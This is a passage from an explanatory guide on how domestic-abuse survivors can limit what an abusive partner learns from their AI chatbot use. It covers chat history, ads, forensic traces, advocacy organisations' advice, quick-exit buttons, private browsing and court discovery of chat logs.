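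The review excluded temporary chats, and it excluded everything else if the user had turned off either setting. Once someone opened the review, it stayed in the chat history as a separate conversation until deleted. A survivor who later deleted her original chats would have had to find and delete the review as well. If OpenAI offers a review for 2026, it will probably arrive around the end of December, when the partner may be at home.

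Other proactive summaries, which an assistant prepares without being asked, carry a similar risk. If one arrives as a notification, the partner can read it on the locked screen.

Advertisements can reveal the subject of a conversation in the same way. OpenAI shows advertisements to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in some countries. During its test, OpenAI selected advertisements partly by matching them to the topic of the current conversation and to past chats. If a survivor asks about rents in the morning, an advertisement for a removal firm might therefore appear that evening while her partner is asking about football on their shared account.

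How likely this is depends on the settings and the region. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that chooses advertisements based on the current question, rough location and device. In that version, ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations only if the user opts in to personalised advertising. Where personalisation is already on, users can turn it off, and advertisements then draw only on the current chat thread. This keeps the survivor's conversations from influencing advertisements in her partner's chat, but a related advertisement can still appear in her own chat while he is watching.

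OpenAI says that advertisers do not receive users' chats or memories, and that advertisements are not allowed near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. But a partner can still see an advertisement on the screen, and one could appear near a question about two-bedroom flats, which may not look sensitive.

The advertising settings also hold traces of a conversation. A screen that OpenAI published lists the advertisements a user has seen, with times and brand names. An advertisement for a letting agency at 11.42 on a weekday morning would show the partner a subject the user may have discussed and a time when he was at work. Search Engine Land found that users delete this history, and the interests ChatGPT infers from it, separately from their other ChatGPT data, so deleting the chat about flats is unlikely to clear either.

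### What forensic examiners have found

Forensic researchers study the data that apps leave on a device, usually so that police can use it as evidence. Their tests show what a determined person with specialist tools might find, which is more than most abusive partners could find.

Dakota State University (2023) reported that, in a test on an iPhone, removing the ChatGPT app also removed the conversation data stored with it. A system database still held the app's name, but nothing more. The test covered one early version of the app.

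In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) examined a single computer running Windows 11 Enterprise, version 22H2. After they removed the ChatGPT app, its replies were still in the computer's working memory if nobody had restarted the machine. Traces of the app remained even after they switched the computer off. Network records also included ChatGPT's web address, so the service may appear in a router log. The researchers didn't test a computer with an encrypted disk, which would be harder to examine when switched off.

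They also looked at the data export that users can request from OpenAI, which contains the user's prompts and account details in ordinary readable files. This may be their most useful finding for a survivor, because a partner needs no special skill to open these files. If she exports her chats as evidence and leaves the copy in the downloads folder of a shared laptop, he can read months of conversation in one place.

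Apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner may keep more on the device than a general assistant does. In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) tested six such apps, including Replika and Character.AI, on a simulated Pixel 8 phone running Android 12. They found that sensitive information often stayed on the device, and they extracted data including conversations in plain text. They had first removed the simulated phone's normal protections, so a partner who borrows a real phone would not see the same files. They also cite a 2024 study by Dragonas and colleagues in which ChatGPT's mobile app left copies of prompts on the phone.

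These remnants matter most to a survivor whose partner works with computers or pays somebody to examine the device, because deleting the app is not enough to protect her from him.

### What Denise can and cannot clear

Even after Denise clears her chats, saved memories and files from Paul's ChatGPT account, the photo of the letting agent's form is still in the tablet's picture gallery. It may also be on Paul's phone if the family's pictures sync. StrongHearts Native Helpline points out that phones by default save the time and location in each photo they take. A tablet may do the same, so if Denise took the picture at the agent's office, Paul could use the photo to find out where the office is.

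The tablet's browser history may list the letting sites she opened from ChatGPT's replies, and a shared browser account would sync that list to Paul's phone. The keyboard may suggest the agent's surname after two letters. If Paul pays for the Go plan, she also has to think about advertisements, which the Plus plan doesn't have. She also sent her sister a link to the conversation about custody, and the link is still in their messages.

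Denise can delete the photo, the browser entries and the advertising data, and she can close the link, if she judges that Paul won't notice. She can't remove the following traces:

- The calls she made to the agent on the family phone plan. The phone company keeps the record, and Paul may be able to see it.
- An assistant app she installs on an Apple device, even for an hour. Family sharing would show it to Paul in the purchase history.
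- Any payment on a card or bank account whose statements Paul reads.
- Emails that have already reached Paul's inbox, such as a notice that someone signed in or requested an export.
- The router's log, if Paul runs the router.
- Copies that other people have made of her shared link, including any in a web archive.
- Anything Paul has already read, photographed, exported or captured with monitoring software.

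The router's log matters least, because Paul expects the tablet to connect to ChatGPT. The calls matter most, because they identify a particular letting agent. If Denise still has calls to make, using a friend's phone would keep them off the family's records, and it would be even better if the agent called her back on that number.

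## What domestic-violence organisations advise about using chatbots

Domestic violence organisations' advice about chatbots largely extends what they already said about phones and email. For example, one of the first things they suggest to a survivor who thinks her phone is unsafe is to borrow a friend's. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American umbrella body, has published two guides. *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (2025) is for survivors, and *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services* is for advocates, the trained workers who support them.

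### Whether to use a chatbot at all

NNEDV's survivors' guide aims to help survivors decide for themselves "if or how" to use AI. NNEDV's *Double Awareness Month 2025* (2025) rejects the idea that survivors should simply get rid of technology, because a survivor on her abuser's phone plan may have no safe way to make a call. The advocates' guide says that AI can give survivors general information, but that a general chatbot should never replace an advocate.

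Tech Safety Canada, a project of the country's network of women's shelters, takes a similar view. Wong (2026), in *Using AI Safely in Survivor Advocacy*, tells shelter workers that survivors may choose to use AI, and that an advocate should then explain the privacy risks and encourage general questions. *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, from Next Step, a local American service, is more discouraging. It warns that an abuser could read a safety plan made with a chatbot, and says an advocate is the best source of accurate information.

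Other organisations run their own chatbots. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States offers an AI chat called Ruth to people who can't reach a live advocate. A specialist chatbot may give better answers, but a partner can still see the conversation on a shared screen. The Hotline also warns visitors that they can't completely erase their internet use.

Refuge, a British charity, once launched a chatbot to teach women how to secure their devices. According to CARE (2026), a Christian campaigning charity, Refuge's recent research with Durham and Swansea universities found that chatbots can help abusers stalk their victims and evade the police. Chayn, an international non-profit, is also concerned about dependence on chatbots. *Before you go*, the last page of its online safety guide, lists "unmanageable AI chatbot relationships" as a harm alongside financial abuse and romance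 scams.

NNEDV's position seems the most workable, because survivors are already using these tools. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) cites a survey in which at least one in four survivors of sexual assault used chatbots to help process what had happened. The survey included only 259 survivors and doesn't show how many people ask a chatbot about an abusive partner.

### Working out who can see

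Before typing anything, a survivor needs to judge whether her partner can see the device or the account. NNEDV's *Survivors’ Guide to Phones* (2021) suggests inferring this from what he seems to know. If he knows that she spoke to someone but not what she said, he may be reading the call log or the bill. If he knows what her messages said, he may be using another device linked to her account or monitoring her phone, or the person she was messaging may have shown him. If he knows what she said in a phone call that he couldn't have overheard, and the other person didn't tell him, he may be using monitoring software.

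The same reasoning works for a chatbot, and is simpler because no other person could have told Paul. If he mentions a rent limit that Denise has given only to ChatGPT, he has probably seen the screen or opened the account.

NNEDV warns that looking up monitoring software on a monitored phone could reveal the search, and advises survivors to use another device. The person who set up the family computer may also control it. *Cover your tracks online*, from the British charity Women's Aid, advises against any safety planning on a computer where someone else may hold the administrator account, which has the most control over the machine.

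A survivor can take precautions without proof that her partner is watching. Chayn tells readers that instinct is a good enough reason to act. Women's Freedom Center's *Internet Technology Safety* says that people who think someone is monitoring them are probably right. That is hard to verify, but it is a sensible assumption when choosing a device, because switching devices unnecessarily is only inconvenient, while using a monitored one may reveal a survivor's plan to leave.

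### A safer device and a separate account

NNEDV's *Technology Safety Plan* recommends that survivors who think someone is monitoring their device use a safer one that the abusive person has never been able to access. myPlan's *Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?* explains that an abuser may give his partner a phone and keep the account in his own name, which can let him see her calls, voicemail and app downloads. A new phone from him may therefore be less safe than a friend's old phone that has been wiped.

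NNEDV's *Securing Devices & Accounts* suggests using a "safer" device, such as a friend's device, a library computer, a university workstation, a computer at a day shelter, or a pay-as-you-go phone bought with cash. It says "safer" because no device is perfectly secure. It warns that some libraries use software from companies that sell data about their users, so a survivor logged in under her real name should think before opening a secret account there. For most survivors, this risk is smaller than the risk of a partner picking up the tablet at home.

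The survivor then needs an account her partner doesn't know about, and she should open it only on safer devices. NNEDV advises her to choose a username that doesn't identify her and to keep the new account separate from her old accounts and phone numbers. For a chatbot, this usually means signing up with a new email address instead of the household's Google account. If she gets a new phone, she should not load a backup of the old one, because this could reinstall monitoring software.

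The old devices and accounts should stay in use. Next Step's *Keep Safe Online* recommends sending unimportant emails from the monitored account so that its use still looks normal. Denise could likewise keep asking for recipes on the kitchen tablet.

### What to leave out

NNEDV's rule for advocates and survivors is "When in doubt, keep the details out." Removing names and addresses may not be enough, because a detailed story can still identify someone. Wong gives shelter staff an example of an unsafe prompt, which includes the names of a survivor and her abuser and the detail that he is using their daughter to spy on her. In the safer version, the staff member asks for help writing a note that a survivor came in and discussed plans for safety.

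Denise could similarly ask what costs people should expect when renting a two-bedroom flat, leaving out the school, her maximum rent and the month. A stranger who saw the question in a data leak would learn little from it. Paul would still know who had asked it, because he knows who uses the tablet. He would learn that she might be thinking of moving, but not where or when. Leaving out details limits the damage if he reads the chat, but she still needs a safer device.

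Chatbots also give only general answers to general questions. A useful safety plan depends on details such as the partner's working hours and who has a key, which a survivor should keep for an advocate. Holding these details back can be hard. Holden reports a concern that affirming replies create a false social bond and lead survivors to share more, so someone who starts by asking about rents may end up describing their whole situation.

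### An advocate's duty of confidentiality

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) distinguishes privacy, which is a person's control over her own information, from confidentiality, which is someone else's duty to protect what she has told them. A chatbot provider may offer good privacy settings and still not owe her the confidentiality that an advocate would.

In the United States, much of this duty of confidentiality is a condition of public funding. With narrow exceptions, the Violence Against Women Act bars services that it funds from disclosing information that identifies a survivor unless she gives informed, written and time-limited consent. The Victims of Crime Act and the Family Violence Prevention and Services Act have similar rules for the services they fund. A service that breaks the rules can lose its funding. Next Step explains that, without a survivor's clear consent,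 its advocates can't even confirm to an outsider that they know her. Some states also recognise a legal privilege for conversations with advocates.

General chatbots fall outside this system because the companies that run them are not acting as funded victim services. Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*, adds that lawyer-client privilege is unlikely to apply either, since the user is not talking to a lawyer. Torek, an attorney at NNEDV, wrote the article after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. She says a company could in theory adapt an AI tool to meet these laws, but most widely available tools do not operate under them.

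The confidentiality duty applies to the service that receives a survivor's information. An American survivor can type her own story into ChatGPT without breaking any rule, but the duty does not protect what she shares. NNEDV thinks a VAWA-funded advocate who pastes in the same story with the survivor's name has probably broken the law. It therefore tells advocates to explain any AI tool they want to use on a survivor's information, and to let her refuse without losing any help.

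Advocates cannot promise complete secrecy either, because some must report certain matters to the authorities. The rules also vary by country. Wong refers Canadian services to federal or provincial privacy law, so Denise, who lives in Britain, would have to ask a British service what it can keep private.

A partner who monitors a survivor's phone can read a web chat with an advocate as easily as a conversation with ChatGPT, even if confidentiality law protects the chat. NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019) therefore tells advocates to begin by asking whether the survivor is worried about monitoring, and to suggest a safer way to talk if she is.

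### Why sudden changes can be dangerous

Locking an abusive partner out of an account can be dangerous because the partner may be nearby when they lose access. The usual advice after an account is broken into, to change the password at once and sign out every other device, protects against a stranger but doesn't account for this risk.

NNEDV warns in its phone guide, before listing any protective steps, that changes to a phone often alert the abuser. The abuser may then force the survivor to unlock the phone or reveal the new password, and may become more abusive. The changes may also erase evidence. According to NNEDV's safety plan, some abusers become more controlling and dangerous when they feel they have lost access to the survivor.

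NNEDV gives no figure for how often this happens, so its warning is based mainly on experience. The warning fits what Freed and colleagues heard about abusers who used threats to get new passwords. The possible harm is severe and a survivor can often wait a day to ask for advice, so even a modest chance of escalation is a good reason to plan first.

Small changes can also attract an abuser's attention. Women's Freedom Center warns that it may be dangerous for a survivor to delete her whole internet history if she doesn't usually do so. Turning off a chatbot's memory could raise suspicion in the same way.

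NNEDV's guide to devices and accounts recommends that a survivor who lives with her abusive partner, or sees him often, use a safer phone and a separate email account, which leave his existing access unchanged. If she no longer lives near him, it recommends removing his devices from her accounts, changing her passwords and adding a second sign-in check, such as a code. An assistant that gives this second set of advice to a survivor who still lives with her abusive partner could put her in danger, even though each step is good security practice.

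Leaving a shared phone plan involves the same choice. The Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets American survivors leave a family plan without a termination fee. Leaving stops the partner from seeing her new calls on the plan, but he may notice that her line is gone.

Before changing anything, a survivor should speak to an advocate on a device her partner can't monitor. The advocate can help her think through how he is likely to react. If it is safe, she can also take screenshots and log what has happened, because changing the settings may erase evidence. NNEDV notes that some survivors keep using the monitored phone to collect evidence while they make their plans on another one.

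### Survivors who can't follow the advice

Much of this advice assumes that a survivor has some money and some time when nobody is watching her. A second phone costs money and has to be hidden. A trip to the library takes time that she may have to account for, and her own phone may show her partner where she went. NNEDV says 99% of survivors experience some form of financial abuse, which can leave them with nothing to spend. Wong lists lack of money, limited digital skills and distance from technical help as major barriers.

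NNEDV suggests cheaper ways to get a device. Some domestic violence programmes provide phones, a friend may have an old one, and Lifeline, a US government scheme, helps people on low incomes pay for phone service. These options reduce the cost, but the survivor still has to hide the phone, and a partner who finds it may react as badly as he would to a changed password. Borrowing a phone for ten minutes is often more realistic because there is nothing to hide afterwards. NNEDV recommends this when a survivor can't set a passcode or her partner demands to know it.

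Talking to another person can also be difficult. Gupta, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *I really just leaned on my community for support*, interviewed nine American survivors of technology-facilitated abuse about how they looked for help. Survivors had trouble recognising the abuse and did not always know that services existed. When they did ask for help, they met disbelief and ineffective advice, and some helpers contacted them in unsafe ways. Abusers could also control the people around a survivor or retaliate when she sought help. Borrowing a friend's phone may therefore be unsafe if the friend is also close to the partner.

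These nine survivors may have had more freedom than many others, since eight had jobs, one was a college student, and all were single or divorced. The interviews covered support in general and did not test whether following safety advice made anyone safer, so they are better evidence of the obstacles than of how well the advice works.

The researchers assumed that abusers might be reading participants' email, so they didn't mention abuse in their messages and used the neutral title "Social support for technology use". They also kept terms for abuse out of the consent and payment documents. Anyone who writes to a survivor, such as an advocate or friend, could take the same care with a text message or a calendar entry.

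Some survivors turn to chatbots because they can't get through to a person. The founders of Aimee Says, a chatbot service for people experiencing abuse, told Nonprofit Quarterly that they created it for survivors who could not reach overburdened services. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025) asked survivors about a proposed support chatbot. They concluded that it could help, but warned that it could harm survivors if it replaced investment in preventing abuse.

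Denise has no second device and little money of her own. She could borrow a phone from another parent at school and call the National Domestic Abuse Helpline, which Refuge describes as free and open 24 hours a day. If she can only use the kitchen tablet, she could ask in a temporary chat how to contact a local service, and leave her questions about flats and custody until she can ask them elsewhere.

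## Quick-exit buttons and clearing browser history

Many websites about domestic violence have a *quick-exit button*, which replaces a sensitive page with a harmless one, such as a weather forecast. A survivor can press it when her partner walks into the room. But the button has little effect on the browser's records and none on a conversation stored in an assistant's account.

### What happens when someone presses the button

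A browser keeps two records that people call "history". One lists the pages a person has opened in a single tab, which the Back button steps through. The other is the browsing history, a saved list of pages from every tab, usually with dates and times. A website has some control over the first but very little over the second.

Suppose Denise searches for a local charity, opens its home page, then its page on housing, and then one headed "Planning to leave". She presses the quick-exit button and a weather forecast appears. What Paul sees if he presses Back depends on how the charity built the button:

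- If it is an ordinary link, Back returns to "Planning to leave". The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) warns visitors that this can happen on its own site, as does the Scottish Child Abuse Inquiry's *Protect your privacy online*.
- If it replaces the current page in the tab's list, Back skips "Planning to leave" but opens the housing page, which has its own entry. The NYS Digital Service's *Comparison of Escape Options*, from New York State, shows that this method takes a single command.
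- If it opens a new tab, Back has nowhere to go, but the charity's page may still be open in the tab behind. SafeLives' *Website safety* describes a button that opens Google in a new tab. One in Four's *Staying Safe Online* describes one that also replaces the old page with BBC News. SafeLives and One in Four are both British charities.
- If it runs through many harmless pages in quick succession, Back leads to one of those. NNEDV's *Designing Websites to Increase Survivor Safety and Privacy* (2020) offers this as an option, but warns that it takes longer to load.

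An exit button that runs through many pages may now put a charity's search ranking at risk. According to Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), since 15 June Google has been able to demote sites whose scripts insert deceptive pages into a visitor's history and stop the Back button from working. The policy doesn't mention exit buttons, and a visitor who presses one wants to leave the page, but a charity that depends on search traffic may still prefer a simpler method.

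In all four cases, the browsing history will normally still list the pages Denise opened, though some websites suggest otherwise. One in Four claims its button "erases any trace of it from your internet history". The Corruption and Crime Commission in Western Australia recommends its button to people who don't want to leave traces in their browser history, then says in the same notice that the button won't clear that history. A survivor who believes such a claim might not check whether the pages are still listed.

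On pages without a quick-exit button, NNEDV suggests that survivors close the browser window by pressing Alt+F4 on Windows or Shift+Command+W on a Mac. This works on any website, including an AI assistant's, but some browsers reopen the same pages the next time they start.

The replacement page also has to be believable. The White Hatter's *Safety Resources “Quick Exit” Buttons Could Be Better* (2024) argues that an empty Google page looks odd if the survivor was just reading something, whereas a weather page gives her an excuse. A commenter on CSS-Tricks, a site for web developers, noted that switching to a very different page may change how much light the screen gives off. *Exit this page*, the British government's guidance on its own button, advises against websites that show personalised suggestions, since these could give the survivor away. An add-on for Drupal, a system for building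 websites, nevertheless lists YouTube and Netflix as common destinations.

### Faults on real websites

In *Click Here to Exit*, Turk and Hutchings (2023) examined the security and usability of exit buttons and similar features on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites, as well as which countries and types of site used them. The buttons typically replaced the current page and occasionally opened extra tabs. Some also removed the page from the browser history.

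Two common faults were that cookie notices covered the exit button and that the button scrolled out of view. A designer could easily miss the first fault, because the notice usually doesn't reappear once someone has answered it. A survivor sees the notice on her first visit, when she knows the site least. Designers can fix both problems by keeping the button on the screen and clear of anything that pops up. Infoxchange, an Australian non-profit, recommends a button that stays in the same place while the visitor scrolls.

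Turk and Hutchings studied the buttons themselves, so their results do not show how often a button kept a survivor safe. The makers of the Drupal add-on recommend the study and say there is still no "correct" way to build an easy exit.

### How the British government built "Exit this page"

The British government's quick-exit button began in March 2020, when a member of the Ministry of Justice's digital team noticed that people using its legal aid service because of domestic abuse had no quick way to hide the page. MoJ Digital's *Trauma-Informed Design* (2023) describes how the team found others working on the same problem, including the child maintenance team at the Department for Work and Pensions. The Scottish Government already had a button. The current version, described in its Design System's *Hide this page*, opens BBC Weather and also responds to the Escape key.

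A working group from these bodies met for about seven months. The Government Digital Service, which maintains the standard parts for government websites, then took over the work and released the button in July 2023. *Exit this page fast with the Design System’s new component* (Government Digital Service, 2023) describes tests of a prototype with people who had experienced domestic abuse and people with accessibility needs. A domestic abuse service in Lancashire helped recruit the first group and supported them during the sessions. According to the project's *Summary of user research*, posted on GitHub by calvin-lau-sig7, participants used a dummy service modelled on a real one that checks eligibility for child maintenance.

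The prototype opened a second tab to help hide the page. Some users didn't realise this had happened and couldn't get back to the service. The prototype was also meant to remove the last page from the browser history, but the team couldn't make this work consistently across a service with several pages, and it gave users a false sense of security. The team dropped both features. These problems are a good reason to be wary of claims that a site can erase a visit.

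The team also gave up on the Escape key. If a dialog box was open, pressing Escape closed the box first and the page stayed open. Several browsers also use Escape to stop a page from loading, so someone who pressed it repeatedly in a panic could stop the weather page from replacing the sensitive one. The team chose three presses of Shift instead, and made the button ignore Shift when the user presses it with another key.

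The button now opens BBC Weather by default, although a service can choose another site. A blank cover appears immediately, so a slow connection doesn't leave the sensitive page in view. The user has five seconds to press Shift three times, and three dots fill in to show progress. For people who control a computer by voice, saying "click exit this page" aloud could alert someone nearby. The team considered giving the button a disguised name such as "BBC Weather", but decided it could confuse people and interfere with other assistive software. Voice users can select the button by its number instead.

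Quick-exit buttons differ between governments. The NSW Design System, for government websites in New South Wales, labels its button "Exit now" and offers pressing Escape twice as an optional shortcut. A survivor therefore can't rely on one shortcut everywhere.

British government services also have to explain the button before a user first sees it. The accompanying guidance, *Help users to Exit a page quickly*, requires a page telling users that the button will not erase their browsing history. The tests had shown that people often made assumptions about whether it would.

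The Ministry of Justice team did not test the button with people who were living with abuse at the time, because this could have retraumatised them. That was reasonable, but it leaves open whether a frightened person would remember to press Shift three times with her partner at the door. The government's guidance also warns that the button may put off people who don't consider themselves at risk, because they may decide the service isn't for them.

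### When the button helps

NNEDV's *Exit From This Website Quickly* and *Exit this site quickly* from WESNET, an Australian network of women's services, describe the quick-exit button's limits in almost the same words. The button helps only if someone is looking over the survivor's shoulder or comes into the room. A partner who later picks up the unlocked device can still read the browsing history, and the button does not stop remote monitoring.

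A quick-exit button can also fail when someone only glances at the screen. Commenting on the Government Digital Service's post, a reader called Gavin pointed out that a button pressed in a private window often loads the new page in that same window. If the new page shows the weather, Paul might wonder why Denise needed a private window to check it. Gavin added that documents have no exit button, and that a site may link to others that have no button or have one in a different place.

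### Whether to clear the browsing history

The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *How to Clear Search History and Other Tech-Safety Tips* recommends clearing browsing history after every visit to a domestic violence site, if possible. The Police Service of Northern Ireland warns that clearing it could make someone more suspicious, and advises users to remove only the sites they want to keep private.

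The Hotline's advice is similar to PSNI's. It also lets survivors choose between deleting everything and deleting selected pages, and it ends by advising them to delete only the Hotline's own pages and related ones. The main difference is that PSNI explains why deleting everything can be dangerous. IHREC and the British government's model safety text give the same warning in very similar wording, so the three warnings probably share an origin. None of them includes figures on how often an empty history makes a partner suspicious, but the warning is consistent with the general advice against sudden changes on a monitored device.

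A survivor has four main options:

1. **Delete everything.** This is the most thorough way to clear the browser's own list, and it suits someone who already does it regularly. On a family tablet with months of recipes and football scores, an empty list is conspicuous. Deleting cookies, the small files that websites store in the browser, may also sign the whole family out of their accounts. IHREC tells readers they can untick the cookies box and still clear the history.
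2. **Delete selected entries.** The rest of the history still looks normal, so this is usually the better choice after an ordinary visit. The survivor has to find the search that led her to the site as well as the pages she opened, and she needs enough time alone to do it. NNEDV recommends deleting entries only if it is safe.
3. **Use a private window next time.** The browser then keeps the pages out of its history, so she has nothing to delete there afterwards. Files she downloads will remain, and monitoring software can still record what she does. She also has to close the window before her partner sees it.
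4. **Leave the history alone.** This makes sense if her partner checks it often and would notice a gap, or if he has probably read it already. It also keeps a record she may need if she expects a court case. She should then do any further searching on a safer device.

Denise's choice depends partly on how often Paul reads the tablet's history. If he never looks at it, deleting three entries for letting agents carries little risk. If he reads it every evening, he may notice that nothing appears between two and three o'clock, when he knows she was at home. In that case, she would be safer looking at those sites somewhere else.

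### What private browsing hides

Private browsing is useful against a partner who reads the browsing history, because it keeps visits out of that history. If a survivor signs in to a website in a private window, however, the website still saves whatever it normally would to their account.

Browsers' explanations of private mode don't help much. In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, Abu-Salma and Livshits (2018) looked at three and found that none explained the mode's main security purpose.

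Official advice can also mislead, as when PSNI's *Covering your tracks online* tells readers how to browse a page "privately with no trace".

An adviser should name the records that private mode leaves out instead of calling it private or safe. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions* (2022), a survey in 12 countries, included questions on whether private mode encrypts data, hides websites from the internet provider or keeps out malware. It does none of these. Another question, whether private mode stops other people who use the device from tracking a person's activities, is harder to answer. Private mode hides browsing from a partner who only opens the history, but not from one who has installed monitoring software.

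### What carries over to a chatbot

A charity's web page is the same for everyone, so a survivor mainly needs to hide that she opened it. With a chatbot, she also has to hide what she wrote. Leaving the page hides the conversation from someone in the room but doesn't remove it from the chat history.

If Denise pressed a quick-exit button during an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, Paul might still be able to find it. The tablet would still be signed in, so pressing Back could reopen the page. Opening ChatGPT again might bring up the last chat or show its title in the list. He could also open the conversation on his phone, without touching the tablet.

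The table shows how each precaution affects the three places where Paul is most likely to look. It applies if Denise is signed in to the shared account and nobody has installed monitoring software.

| What Denise does | The screen | The tablet's browsing history | The account's chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses a quick-exit button | Shows another page | The visit usually stays | The conversation stays |
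| Closes the browser window | Shows whatever was behind it | The visit stays | The conversation stays |
| Deletes the browser entries | Doesn't change | The visit goes | The conversation stays |
| Deletes the conversation | No longer shows the chat | The visit stays | The conversation goes |
| Uses an ordinary chat in a private window | Shows the chat until she closes the window | No visit appears | The conversation stays |
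| Uses a temporary chat in an ordinary window | Shows the chat until she leaves it | The visit stays | No conversation appears unless she saves it |
| Uses a temporary chat in a private window | Shows the chat until she closes the window | No visit appears | No conversation appears unless she saves it |

The option in the last row leaves the fewest traces, but it may not suit Denise. A private window doesn't normally share the browser's existing sign-in, so she would have to sign in to Paul's account again, which could trigger an email to him. The family already uses ChatGPT on the tablet, so a visit in the browsing history wouldn't stand out unless the page title revealed the subject. She may therefore attract less attention by using an unpersonalised temporary chat in the ordinary window and closing it before Paul comes in.

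A survivor shouldn't assume that a chatbot has a quick-exit button, or that one on the surrounding website also ends the conversation. An advocate who recommends a chatbot can test this by asking a harmless question, leaving in the middle of the reply, pressing Back, reopening the chatbot, and then checking the same account on another device.

A chatbot's designers also have to decide what happens to the conversation when someone uses the exit. The British government asks its services to make a similar decision about anything typed into a form, and suggests sending the user first to an address that clears this information and then to a weather website. A charity's chatbot with no user accounts could clear the conversation in the same way. On a shared account, signing the user out would stop the Back button from reopening the chat, but Paul would find the tablet signed out. Deleting the conversation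 would also remove it from Paul's phone, but one accidental press could destroy a survivor's only record of an incident.

Accidental presses are more likely in a chatbot because people type so much. Another commenter on the Government Digital Service's post noted that iPhone users sometimes tap Shift three times in a row while trying to turn on capitals. An accidental exit from a web page would only interrupt someone's reading, but in a temporary chat it could lose the helpline number the user had just asked for.

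## Chat logs in court cases

An abusive partner who faces a survivor in court may be able to get her chatbot conversations without access to her device or password. In American civil cases, including divorces, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial. This process, called *discovery*, can cover chat logs much as it covers emails.

TechSpot's *ChatGPT conversations could end up in court* reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public. Infobae's *ChatGPT entra en escena judicial* (2026) describes one case in which a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over the effects of social media. The defence obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had tried to make sense of something his father said about a payout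 of millions. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome.

According to the Daily Herald, the chat transcripts in the cases the Post covered often came from searches of people's devices. Spouses' demands for each other's chat logs are less well documented, though family lawyers now warn clients about them.

### Asking the survivor or asking the provider

The partner's easier option is to demand the chats from the survivor. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that a party must hand over relevant material in her "possession, custody, or control". A survivor who can sign in and export her chats controls them, even though they are stored on a company's servers. In an earlier case about email, a federal court in Kansas ordered a litigant to let the email provider release stored messages.

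The main limits on a demand for chat logs are relevance and privilege, the right to keep certain confidential communications out of evidence. A survivor's lawyer can object if the partner asks for her whole history, since most of it may be unrelated to the case, such as recipes and homework. Protection-order hearings often happen quickly, which leaves less time for discovery, but the rules differ between states. *AI chat history* (London, 2026) warns divorcing couples in California that their AI conversations may be neither private nor privileged.

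A demand to the provider is harder to enforce. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications from disclosing their contents, with exceptions for criminal investigations but none for civil discovery. A court has held that Facebook and MySpace could not release private messages in response to a civil subpoena (a legal demand for evidence). An article in Colorado Lawyer predicts that courts will treat chatbot providers the same way, but says that no reported decision on the point was known at the time.

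Congress wrote the Act long before people talked to chatbots, so it is unclear which of the Act's two types of provider OpenAI would be. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford's law school, examined a government affidavit that seemed to treat OpenAI as one of the two without specifying which. Some lawyers are less confident that the Act would protect a survivor. Blair & Kim's *Your AI Chatbot Conversations Aren't Private*, from a law firm in Washington State, says that a spouse could subpoena the provider.

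OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers that it will release user data in civil cases only as the law permits, and will notify the user first where that is legally possible and appropriate. This could give a survivor time to object, but on a shared account the notice may go to her partner's email address. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives American police the contents of chats, which is a higher bar than for basic account details.

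In England and Wales, the family court controls what evidence the parties must produce. If Denise had her own account, Paul would have to persuade a judge that her chats mattered to an issue in the case. Under the Family Procedure Rules, the court can order someone outside the case, such as OpenAI, to disclose documents only if this is necessary to deal with the case fairly or to save costs. The order might be difficult to enforce against a foreign company. But Denise used Paul's account, so he can print the conversations without asking anyone.

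### Why chatbot conversations are rarely privileged

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of fraud, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was under investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home.

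Rakoff gave several reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations and might disclose them to others. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, though Rakoff thought privilege might have applied if they had. Giving the lawyers the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged.

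He also relied on the argument that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who owes duties to a client and can face discipline. By that reasoning, a survivor's conversations with a chatbot used as a therapist would not be privileged either. Torek adds that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, does not cover most general chatbots. The confidentiality rules that bind publicly funded advocates do not cover them either.

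American courts disagree about whether AI conversations qualify for a separate protection that covers *work product*, meaning material someone prepares for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that Heppner's documents did not qualify because he had made them on his own initiative. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado ruled in *Morgan v. V2X* that a person without a lawyer could claim the protection for AI conversations. Such a person has to plan the case alone, and the court thought it reasonable to expect some privacy when using a chatbot to do it.

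In June, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) followed *Morgan* in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York business dispute. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and replies about the case. Fischer cancelled the subpoena, but New York protects only material prepared solely for litigation, and an opponent can overcome that protection by showing a substantial need for the material and undue hardship in getting an equivalent.

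A Texas court also rejected Rakoff's reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The court still ordered the plaintiff to disclose the discovery materials it had given to ChatGPT.

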